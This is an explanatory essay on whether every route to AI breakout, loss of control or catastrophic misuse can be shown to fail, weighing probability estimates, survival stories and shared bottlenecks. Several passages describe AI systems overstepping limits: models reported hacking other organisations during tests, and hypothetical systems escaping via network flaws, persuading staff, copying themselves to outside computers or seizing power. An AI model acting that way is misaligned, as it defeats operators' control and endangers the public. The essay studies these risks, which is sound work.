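# Can AI breakout be ruled out? The evidence for and against the claim that every route will fail

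## What it means to say that every AI breakout route will fail

AI breakout occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set. It ranges from a program getting out of a test environment for an afternoon to a lasting loss of human control over AI. Some people believe that every route to the serious end of that range will fail, as will every attempt to use AI to cause a catastrophe. This is the all-routes-fail claim. Its flat version is that no route will succeed, and its numerical version is that the total probability of success is below some small stated number. Both versions are hard to support because they cover routes that nobody has thought of yet.

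If every AI breakout route will fail, much of the effort that goes into containing advanced AI is unnecessary, and slowing the technology down gives up benefits for nothing. If the claim is wrong, a government that relied on it will have skipped preparations that take years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

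The question reached a wide public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent (Hall, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave safeguards more time. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga,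 2026) reported this alongside the two companies' admissions in July that their models had hacked into other organisations during tests. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, said such incidents were "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Other critics objected to the debate itself. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wanted attention on data centres and AI in warfare. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argued that the industry had imposed the whole story and that the right reply was to challenge its framing rather than its numbers.

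These people were often not contradicting one another, because they were talking about different things. Hubinger was talking about extinction, Amodei about the internet, and Christiano about a loss of control that nobody could reverse. LeCun's remark about prevention concerned break-ins that had already happened. A person could consistently accept two of these statements and reject the other two.

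### Breakout, harmful misuse and routes

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is a program, usually trained on data, that turns inputs into outputs. A system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent can make plans and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. The paper uses "control" to mean monitoring a system after it has been built and intervening where needed.

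Breakout is a failure of control in which an AI exceeds the limits set on it. Those limits may be technical, as with a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment for running software that might do damage), or they may be permissions or plain instructions. An agent that is told to work on one company's network and moves on to another's has broken out to some degree, even if no technical barrier stood in its way.

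Harmful misuse is people using an AI system to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The system may do exactly what its user asks, so even a perfect sandbox offers no protection against a malicious user. Misuse and breakout can overlap. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone might deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good.

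A route is one way breakout or harmful misuse could happen. Veiga lists some that experts have imagined for a global catastrophe: deploying weapons, identifying a lethal pathogen, manipulating governments into conflict, and disrupting the networks that supply food, energy and communications. The number of routes depends on how finely they are divided, since a cyberattack could count as one route or ten thousand. The length of a list of blocked routes therefore proves little, and what matters is whether the list is complete. Unlisted routes are those an analysis does not name, either because they were overlooked or because nobody could yet conceive of them.

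People could lose control of AI without a breakout. *The International AI Safety Report 2026* separates active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that their own control weakens. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) mentions competitive pressure and strong trust in AI decisions as reasons people might do this. Passive loss of control doesn't require any system to cross a limit, so showing that every breakout route fails would not rule it out.

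### How far a breakout goes

Four outcomes are worth keeping apart, in rough order of gravity:

- An AI system leaves a test environment, or otherwise reaches computers that its operators meant to keep from it.
- An AI system runs unsupervised on outside computers, where its operators cannot simply switch it off.
- An AI system causes a catastrophe, with deaths or destruction on a very large scale.
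- Humans permanently lose control over AI.

A route can skip some of these outcomes. A system with authority over a power grid could cause a catastrophe without leaving the machines on which its operators installed it, and harmful misuse can lead directly to catastrophe without any breakout. Reaching one outcome also does not mean that the next will follow. An agent that escapes a sandbox can be returned to it or deleted the same day.

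Researchers have drawn up similar scales. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) has three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps with great sacrifice. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* places the same three degrees on two axes, severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the consequences). Deviation is low on both, bounded loss of control is severe but does not persist, and strict loss of control is high on both. The scale has no name for an outcome that persists but does little harm. A system that kept copying itself around the internet but did little else would belong there. The two camps disagree on questions like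 whether to count such a system as a small event or the start of a large one.

*The International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems (those that can perform a wide variety of tasks) coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either "extremely costly or impossible". This strict definition excludes ordinary cases in which a model does something its developers did not want, but it includes some losses of control that could be reversed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* uses a much wider definition, in which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A brief break-in during a test could meet the wider definition and fall far short of the stricter one. The claim that AI will never escape our control may therefore already be false under the wider definition, while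 remaining an open question under the stricter one.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that breakout will not happen may mean that it is impossible, that its probability is below some threshold, or that nobody has yet shown a convincing route to it. Evidence that is enough to establish one of these claims can give almost no support to another.

Showing that breakout is impossible requires a reason that covers every route, including the unlisted ones, so inspecting routes one at a time is not enough. The reason could be a law of nature, a mathematical proof, or a shared bottleneck, meaning a step that every route must pass through, so that blocking it blocks them all. Two of the sceptical arguments that Bengio and colleagues record have this form, namely that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities and that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour.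 Bengio and colleagues also name three conditions for active loss of control: a system must have sufficient capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them in harmful ways, and people must deploy it where it has or can gain the opportunity. Removing any one of these conditions would close every route of this kind, but it would have to stay removed for every system and every operator over the whole period that the claim covers. Propensity looks especially hard to remove from every system, since a person with a motive can supply it by instruction.

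A claim that the probability of breakout is below a stated number is weaker than a claim that every route is closed, because it allows some routes to stay open so long as they are jointly improbable. The number has to be explicit. One reader might take "negligible" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a billion, and evidence that comfortably supports the first may not support the second. The estimate also has to account for unlisted routes and for argument failure, the possibility that the reasoning behind the number is wrong.

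The most modest version of the claim is that no one has yet explained convincingly how a breakout would succeed, which is a judgement about existing arguments and not a direct prediction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, asks how a machine with both the motive and the intelligence to take over would then bring about the death of every human, and reports never having seen a sophisticated answer. The best attempt Marcus knows is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, which Marcus finds weak at exactly that step. Finding gaps in the best available accounts supports this version of the claim, and producing a better account would defeat it.

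How much does the lack of a convincing route tell us about the probability? It depends on how likely it is that somebody would have found and published a real route by now. If many competent people have looked hard in the right places, their silence is informative. It is less informative where the route would run through abilities that no human planner has, or where anyone who found it would have good reason to keep quiet, as with a new biological weapon. Marcus's title goes further than the missing account alone could carry it, since it is a flat prediction. It does have other support. Marcus also argues that present machines are neither superintelligent nor trying to take over, and the title sets a date, 2030, which makes the prediction far easier to defend than one about all time. (Marcus presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually.)

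LeCun's phrase "totally preventable" is different again. It means that people could stop a breakout, whereas the claim that every route will fail requires that they stop it every time. LeCun told Forlini that the sandboxes in the recent incidents were "leaky and horribly designed". That is a reason to think better ones would have held, but it equally raises the question of who will make sure that everybody builds them.

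The claim can be tested only if it specifies the outcome, the time span and the AI systems it covers. "AI will never get out of control" specifies none of them, so a supporter can dismiss any apparent counterexample by saying that it was not the kind of control they meant. *The International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, found that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Researchers can check this finding because it specifies an outcome and a set of systems, but it will go out of date as new systems are built. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of task that AI agents can carry out on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Five years at that pace would multiply it by nearly 400, so a claim about AI systems over the next five years is mostly about systems that nobody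 has built or tested.

### Why "all" is harder to support than "one"

A single successful breakout would refute the claim that every route fails. A failed attempt shows only that one route, tried in one way against one set of defences, did not work. Even after a thousand failures, the next route may still be open. In the 1930s, the philosopher of science Karl Popper built an account of scientific method on this asymmetry between refuting a general claim and proving it.

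A claim that every case fails can be checked directly when the cases form a closed list. For example, someone can show that all forty doors in a building are locked by trying each one. Breakout routes form no such list, because new models bring new abilities, operators connect them to new things, and a capable agent or a human attacker will look for whatever the defenders did not check. Failed attempts can still lower the probability that a reasonable person gives to success, particularly when the attempts were serious and varied, but no number of them can bring it to zero.

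A breakout refutes only the claim that its particular outcome will never happen. The break-ins of July 2026 refute the claim that no AI system will ever get past the limits of a test, but they don't refute the claim that no AI system will ever cause a permanent loss of control. The observation that would refute that second claim is the disaster itself, so anyone who wants to know beforehand whether the claim is true has to rely on indirect evidence.

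Universal negatives can still be well supported, and often are. The standard example is the claim that perpetual motion is impossible. Inventors spent centuries proposing machines that would do work forever without any source of energy, and in 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris resolved to stop examining them. The case against them then rested largely on mechanics and a long record of failure. It became much stronger in the 1840s, when physicists established that energy is conserved. A physicist can now reject any new design, including one that nobody had listed, without finding its flaw, because the law applies to what goes into the machine and what comes out, however the wheels and magnets are arranged.

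No known law of nature forbids a program from getting past a barrier that people have built, and human intruders regularly get past such barriers. Anyone who claims that every breakout route will fail therefore needs another reason that applies to all of them. One possible reason is that every AI system needs electricity and runs on hardware that somebody could unplug. This argument works while the operators know where the system is running and can get to the switch, but it is much weaker once copies are running on other people's computers.

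A route that nobody can rule out may still be unlikely to succeed, just as a lottery ticket that could win probably won't. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues recount, several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Given the stakes, the companies took that possibility as reason enough for precautions, although they had not found that the models would give such help. A claim that breakout is likely needs its own evidence. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, told Hall that a sufficiently motivated and smart collective of agents "will figure out a way". Until someone names a route, the claim that one exists needs indirect support just as much as the claim that there is none.

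## How probabilities combine over many routes and many steps

The numerical version of the all-routes-fail claim is about a total, the chance that at least one route succeeds. The chances of the separate routes do not fix this total, but they do confine it to a range. It cannot be lower than the chance of the likeliest route, because whenever that route succeeds, at least one has. It cannot be higher than all the chances added together, because adding them counts every case in which some route succeeds, and counts a case twice if two routes succeed in it. For routes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

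largest of p₁ … pₙ ≤ P(at least one route succeeds) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ

If ten routes each have a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is between 1 and 10 percent, depending on how the routes are related. It is 1 percent if they all succeed or fail together, perhaps because a single flaw would open all of them. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.6 percent. If no two can succeed together, it is 10 percent. To keep the total under 1 percent when the routes are independent, each must average about 0.1 percent. Unlisted routes add to this risk, and their contribution has to be estimated from something other than the list.

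Real routes are usually related but not identical. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that computer defences are weak against advanced AI in general, and that each of the ten routes has a 10 percent chance of working if they are weak and no chance otherwise. Each route alone still has a 1 percent chance, but the chance that at least one works is about 6.5 percent, compared with 9.6 percent if the routes were independent. A common cause therefore lowers the total, but it has to be very strong to bring the total close to 1 percent.

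Closing one route can also make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on ways that AI could go wrong, gives the example of restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted parties, which reduces some dangers but may increase the danger that power becomes too concentrated. An analyst who rules out one route because of a new safeguard may therefore have to raise the probability of another.

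### When any one route is enough

An outcome is disjunctive if any one of several things would cause it, and conjunctive if it needs all of them. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that a disjunctive outcome is at least as likely as its most likely cause, while a conjunctive outcome is at most as likely as its least likely condition. Real disasters mix the two. For example, a disaster might happen if A and B both occur, or if C does.

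The researcher Kaj Sotala made the disjunctive case in a 2018 book chapter. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* starts from the story most people have in mind, in which a research group builds a machine with general intelligence, and it becomes vastly smarter than people, escapes, and takes over the world. Critics object that this story is full of specific details, and Sotala agrees. Each added detail makes that particular story less likely, but it does not make the same general sort of outcome less likely if other details would have produced it just as well.

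Sotala therefore lists alternatives for each part of the story. An AI system could escape, either through a technical weakness or by manipulating people. Its owners could also release it on purpose, because competitors are doing so, or because they are criminals, think it deserves freedom, are desperate, or are sure that it is safe. It could even be in charge while still confined, if it officially only advises a company but nobody dares to go against its advice. Skill in one "crucial capability", such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation, might be enough for a catastrophe, which Sotala takes to mean ten million or more deaths, even if the AI is not smarter than people at everything.

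The routes can also affect one another. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many AI systems with modest abilities turn on their developers despite poor odds, because each expects a rival to act first if it waits. Society eventually contains them, but only after catastrophic damage. Sotala also suggests that such a catastrophe would weaken institutions and make a later, worse one more likely. Multiplying the routes' chances of failure as if they were independent would leave out these effects.

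Sotala's list is good evidence that refuting the standard story does not refute the danger. But it includes no probabilities, and the combined probability of many very unlikely routes can still be small.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (2022) puts the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) within our lifetimes at more than 90 percent. AGI means roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Soares argues that survival is the narrow target, in reply to people who took the prediction to be about one narrow, improbable disaster. Survival requires three broad things to go right. The state of the world has to allow some organisation the time and freedom to use AGI well. Researchers have to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. And the first organisation to get there has to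 be able to tell a real solution from a false one, under great pressure, without leaking the technology. Each of these has a long list of further requirements. Ruin is disjunctive because failure at any of them could be enough to cause it. The figure excludes harmful misuse.

If three requirements each had an independent 50 percent chance of going right, the chance of all three would be 12.5 percent. Soares admits that the real ones are not independent. Solving one problem would be a sign of competence, and competent people would probably solve the others too, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. Adding problems to the list cannot lower the chance of survival below the chance that Soares is wrong about how competent humanity will be. The 90 percent figure therefore comes mostly from a low opinion of that competence, for which Soares cites the United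 States government's handling of COVID-19. A reader with a higher opinion of humanity's competence can accept the whole list and still reach an estimate much lower than 90 percent.

A commenter on the post, titotal, noticed another gap. Soares takes it almost for granted that an early AGI that turned against humanity would win, but never states this as a premise. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, argues disjunctively for a related claim, that AI with general scientific ability could quickly outperform humans because it might have many separate advantages, such as speed or mathematical skill, any one of which would be enough. But defeating everyone is harder than outperforming scientists, so the claim that AI could do it needs its own argument.

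### When every step has to happen

The best-known conjunctive estimate is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that surpass the best humans at some powerful skill, make and carry out plans, and understand what it would mean to gain power over people. Carlsmith asks how likely it is that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

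| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
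| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Permanent loss of human control is the fifth premise, so its estimated probability is the product of the first five figures, 5.4 percent. The third and fifth premises, at 40 percent each, lower the result the most. The third figure reflects uncertainty about how hard it will be to make systems safe enough in practice. The fifth is no higher because $1 trillion of damage falls far short of the defeat of humanity, and people would have strong reason to respond to it.

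Carlsmith calls these numbers unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and the central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from 5 percent to more than 10 percent, a small change compared with that earlier spread. Anyone who cites the original 5 percent as evidence of low risk should at least cite the revision too.

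A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reached a lower figure when reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, sets out the calculation in a rebuttal. Bentham's Bulldog names five things that could save us, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it have failed. There is a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds AI agents far more capable than people, a 70 percent chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough, and a 70 percent chance that better methods succeed if ordinary training doesn't. Then there is a 60 percent chance that a near miss frightens people into shutting the technology down, and a 20 percent chance that the AI could not defeat humanity even if it tried. Disaster needs all five to fail:

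0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or 2.6 percent

The 2.6 percent figure covers only routes in which an AI system's own goals are the problem. Bentham's Bulldog gives misuse a separate 8 percent. By the limits given above, the blogger's combined estimate is between 8 and 10.6 percent, so the 2.6 percent that critics and supporters argue over is the smaller part of the total. Bentham's Bulldog calls running even a 2.6 percent risk insane.

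### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* raises an objection that applies to both estimates. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and given each a 50 percent chance, which multiplies out to 1.6 percent. When Yudkowsky was writing, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74 percent. Trump went on to win the nomination.

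Yudkowsky finds three mistakes that people tend to make with this method:

- They forget that the stages are connected. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than the forecaster believed, and the chances for the fifth should rise accordingly. Even people who know this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise moves them less than living through one.
- They overlook ways around a stage. If there is more than one way to reach the outcome, some of the listed stages may be unnecessary.
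- They dislike extreme probabilities. If nobody wants to say 98 percent, then adding enough stages will make anything look unlikely.

The effect of the last of these is easy to calculate. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, supposes that somebody splits a claim with a real 90 percent chance of being true into two dozen parts. Giving each part a modest-sounding 95 percent and multiplying as if the parts were independent yields only about 29 percent. To get back to 90 percent, each part would need 99.6 percent, a figure most people would hesitate to write down. Either side can use the same trick. In the dialogue, the optimist raises the problem against a pessimist who has argued that two dozen things will change when AI becomes more powerful than people and that surely not all of them will go well.

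Multiplying is still valid. As a comment on the dialogue points out, the chance of four things all happening is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The errors come from the numbers people put in and from treating optional stages as necessary. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman answered that each figure had taken the earlier ones into account, and he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. That is reasonable, since one election proves little about a method. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) discusses the claim that people commonly make the opposite error of not multiplying the probabilities along a chain at all, which would make a long chain look far more likely than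 it is.

Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He concedes that his estimate of about 5 percent is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. To test whether using six stages had lowered the estimate, he also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. The test is weak, as he more or less admits, because he already knew the old answer when he chose the new numbers and was trying to be consistent.

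Harms argues that Bentham's Bulldog makes all three mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog had already said that each probability assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms replies that saying this doesn't ensure the numbers reflect it, and the objection looks right for at least one pair of them. Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training a 70 percent chance of making AI safe, and gives better methods the same chance if ordinary training fails. But the failure of ordinary training would be evidence that the problem is hard. Lowering the second figure to 40 percent would double the total, to 5.2 percent.

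Harms also objects to estimating the probability of each stage from a vague sense that the future is uncertain. Humanity has to survive every year of the next century to survive the whole century, and 99 percent may feel like a fair guess for any one year. Over a hundred years, those guesses compound to a 63 percent chance of disaster. Harms doesn't believe that figure and offers it as an example of bad reasoning, because it comes from combining plausible guesses and nobody has argued for the result.

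Harms mentions three ways around the stages: misuse, a single hostile system among many safe ones, and people gradually giving up power to keep up with competitors. There are also possibilities that nobody has identified. It is fair to add all of these to the total, but lists of routes have a problem of their own.

TFD explains in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* that if someone adds up the chances of many routes to an outcome and overestimates each by a little, the total will be far too high. People seldom write this sum down. More often they just say that the case is disjunctive and leave the listener to feel that the total must be large. Adding the chances is exact only when no two routes can happen together, and otherwise it gives an upper limit.

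Overestimates are easy to make because a route that takes one line to describe usually requires many things to all happen. "An AI system builds a biological weapon" requires the system to have the knowledge, get hold of materials and equipment, find people or machines to do the laboratory work, and go unnoticed throughout. Suppose each of ten routes has six independent steps with a 50 percent chance each. Each route then has a 1.6 percent chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one succeeds is at most about 16 percent. Someone who judged each route from its one-line description could give it 5 percent and, by adding the ten, arrive at 50 percent. Listing more steps lowers an estimate and listing more routes raises it, and the person making the estimate chooses how many of each to list.

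### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories*, a paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, describes four main ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy us (technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (cultural plateau). If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might be compatible with our survival (alignment), or we might reliably detect and disable any system whose goals are not (oversight). The paper defines survival as avoiding, over a few thousand years, extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, so a future in which AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of freedom would count.

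They compare the four safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster gets through only if the holes line up. If each safeguard has a 50 percent chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25 percent. It falls to 0.01 percent if each safeguard has a 90 percent chance of working, and rises to about 66 percent if each has a 10 percent chance. A ninefold difference in the estimate for each safeguard therefore produces a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of destruction.

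The model shows how confident a person has to be to keep their estimate of the risk low, but it can't establish what the risk is. Cappelen and colleagues consider someone who puts the chance that at least one plateau occurs at no more than 80 percent. To keep the chance of destruction below 5 percent, that person has to believe that alignment or oversight would succeed at least 75 percent of the time against extremely powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues find such confidence hard to justify and conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5 percent. Their conclusion depends on their reasons for doubting each safeguard, since a strong optimist could use the same arithmetic to reach a much lower estimate.

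The chance that every safeguard fails is higher when safeguards tend to fail together, whereas the chance that at least one route succeeds is lower when routes tend to succeed together. For example, four safeguards that each fail half the time would all fail together half the time if the same weakness caused every failure. Cappelen and colleagues avoid treating safeguards as independent by making each probability depend on the failure of the earlier safeguards. But someone then has to judge how well oversight would work after alignment has already failed, when AI systems might well be actively working against their overseers.

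When one safeguard works, it can make another less likely to work. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Since nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, a ban might have followed. Anyone who multiplies the safeguards' probabilities together therefore has to consider that a success in 2030 may make a later ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

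They acknowledge that their four stories may also be incomplete, and they leave room for others. A missing story would leave out a safeguard and make the estimate of the danger too high, whereas a missing route would make it too low.

### One situation, two descriptions

"At least one route succeeds" and "not every route fails" describe the same event, so any situation that can be described as a set of routes, each with its steps, can also be described as a set of safeguards, each with its holes. Soares and Carlsmith therefore need not have different theories of how the world works, even though disaster seems easy in one account and hard in the other.

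Suppose an AI system could leave its confinement either through a flaw in the network or by persuading an employee to let it out, and that each method has a 10 percent chance of working. It would then have to find outside computers to run on, which has a 20 percent chance, and all three chances are independent. One way to calculate the chance that the system ends up running unsupervised elsewhere is to multiply the chances that each safeguard fails. Confinement fails 19 percent of the time (one minus 0.9 × 0.9) and the denial of outside computers fails 20 percent of the time, which gives 0.19 × 0.20, or 3.8 percent. Another way is to combine the two routes, the flaw followed by the computers and the persuasion followed by the computers, which each have a 2 percent chance. Treating these routes as independent gives 3.96 percent, which is slightly too high because they share their last step.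 Correcting for the shared step gives 3.8 percent again.

In a case this small, a careful person will get the same answer however the problem is described. With AI, nobody has the component probabilities and people estimate them by judgement, so the description can change the answer. *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* accepts that framing the task as avoiding a catastrophe, as Carlsmith does, should be fine in principle, but argues that it "biases risk estimates downward". This is partly because someone going through the premises of a disaster finds it hard to keep in mind how many different actors would have to behave well. Someone who starts from a good outcome and asks what it requires will think of them sooner. Cappelen and colleagues chose their framing for a similar effect. A story of destruction sounds speculative, and they wanted sceptics to notice that a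 story of survival may be just as speculative.

A published probability can change fivefold mostly because its author rearranged the calculation. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* estimates the probability that AI destroys humanity, known in slang as P(doom), by going through eleven claims, any one of which would be enough to avert disaster. Working through them gave 37.5 percent the first time and 42.2 percent about a year later, in 2026, a rise the author attributes to new evidence. The published headline figure went from 3.38 percent to 17.42 percent, mostly because the author changed how the initial result was discounted for possible bias and other people's opinions. This example comes from one person's estimates and does not test the effect of framing experimentally.

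The way people report an uncertain product can also cause confusion. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent but prefers to say that we more probably than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent, because averages can mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. That may be the better summary of what the world is probably like, but it doesn't support a claim that the overall probability is below some number. If someone is 90 percent sure that the risk is 0.1 percent but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 20 percent, the overall probability of disaster is about 2 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the case they consider unlikely.

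### The shared bottleneck

In the example of the network flaw and the employee, both routes needed outside computers. Someone who could deny the system outside computers would stop both at once, and would also stop a third way out of confinement that nobody had thought of. That step is a shared bottleneck. Wherever there is one, at least one route succeeding implies that something got through the bottleneck, and so:

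P(at least one route succeeds) ≤ P(something gets through the bottleneck)

If every route must pass through the same bottleneck, it doesn't matter how many routes there are, how they are related, or whether anyone has listed them. Short of a law of nature or a mathematical proof, a shared bottleneck is therefore the strongest basis for claiming that every route will fail. It answers the objection about unlisted routes without anyone having to guess how many there are.

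Anyone who relies on a bottleneck has to show that the outcome itself requires that step, not just that every listed route happens to include it. Escape from confinement isn't a bottleneck, since Sotala describes routes in which owners release an AI system on purpose or the system takes charge without ever leaving. Carlsmith's six premises aren't bottlenecks either, since Carlsmith admits that a catastrophe could bypass some of them. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have proposed four requirements for AI to cause human extinction, which are also candidate bottlenecks.

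Ability is a better candidate, because every route requires an AI system able to carry it out. Cappelen and colleagues define their technical plateau so that it rules out catastrophic misuse as well as hostile AI. But it is hard to say which ability is necessary. Superhuman intelligence is not if Sotala is right that a single dangerous skill could be enough, or if, as Cappelen and colleagues suggest, millions of AI systems of roughly human ability could be a threat through their numbers and their control of the economy and weapons. A looser definition of the necessary ability makes it more certain that every route needs it, but also makes it harder to argue that AI will never have it.

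Monitoring computer chips is another possibility, and Cappelen and colleagues discuss proposals to do this. Developers train large AI models on specialised chips that are scarce and very hard to make. If monitoring worked everywhere, it could block any route that requires training a new, more powerful model. Routes that use an existing model would remain open, including those in which a person steals a copy and misuses it.

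Even if every route passes through a single bottleneck, the safeguard there has to keep working. Cappelen and colleagues observe that most safety techniques depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor who may miss a warning or a shutdown switch that may not work. An AI system or a human attacker may also target the safeguard itself, so its record against accidents is a poor guide to how well it will withstand an attack. Small chances of failure also accumulate across systems and over the years. If the years are independent, keeping the total chance of failure under 1 percent for a century means keeping the chance of a failure anywhere in the world to about one in ten thousand a year. If a thousand separate systems had to be contained, with independent chances of escape, the chance for each would have to be about one in ten million a year.

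## Safety calculations in physics and the chance that the argument is wrong

A law of nature is the best kind of bottleneck, because no one can get around it. Physicists have relied on such laws several times to argue that an experiment would not destroy the world.

The earliest case began in 1942, at a small meeting in Berkeley about the design of an atomic bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as plutonium. Light nuclei can instead release energy by fusing, but only if they are hot enough to overcome their electrical repulsion. The physicist Edward Teller asked whether a bomb might heat the air so much that its nitrogen would start to fuse. If the energy from that fusion set off fusion in the air next to it, the reaction could spread around the planet.

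J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to Arthur Compton, then his superior. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that the two men decided they needed experiments to be sure. Hans Bethe, who would lead the theory division at Los Alamos, calculated that a chain reaction was very improbable. But before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists who went ahead with the test were relying on theory. Bethe had no doubts about it. He recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*) that he had worried only that a component he had helped to design would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

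### The energy balance

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in August 1946, in the secret Los Alamos report LA-602. Nuclear burning can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy to its surroundings, so the physicists had to compare these two rates.

To calculate the gain, they needed to know how often nitrogen nuclei fuse and how much energy each fusion releases. They had no measurements of how often the nuclei fuse, so they deliberately guessed high and assumed that it happens every time they touch. They also assumed that every fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts, the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and helium. (An electronvolt is a very small unit of energy, and a chemical reaction releases about one per atom.) They checked other reactions, such as those between nitrogen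 and the hydrogen in water vapour, and found that these would not add enough energy to matter.

The energy is lost mainly through electrons. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them, and an electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy far away, where it is too thinly spread to keep the reaction going.

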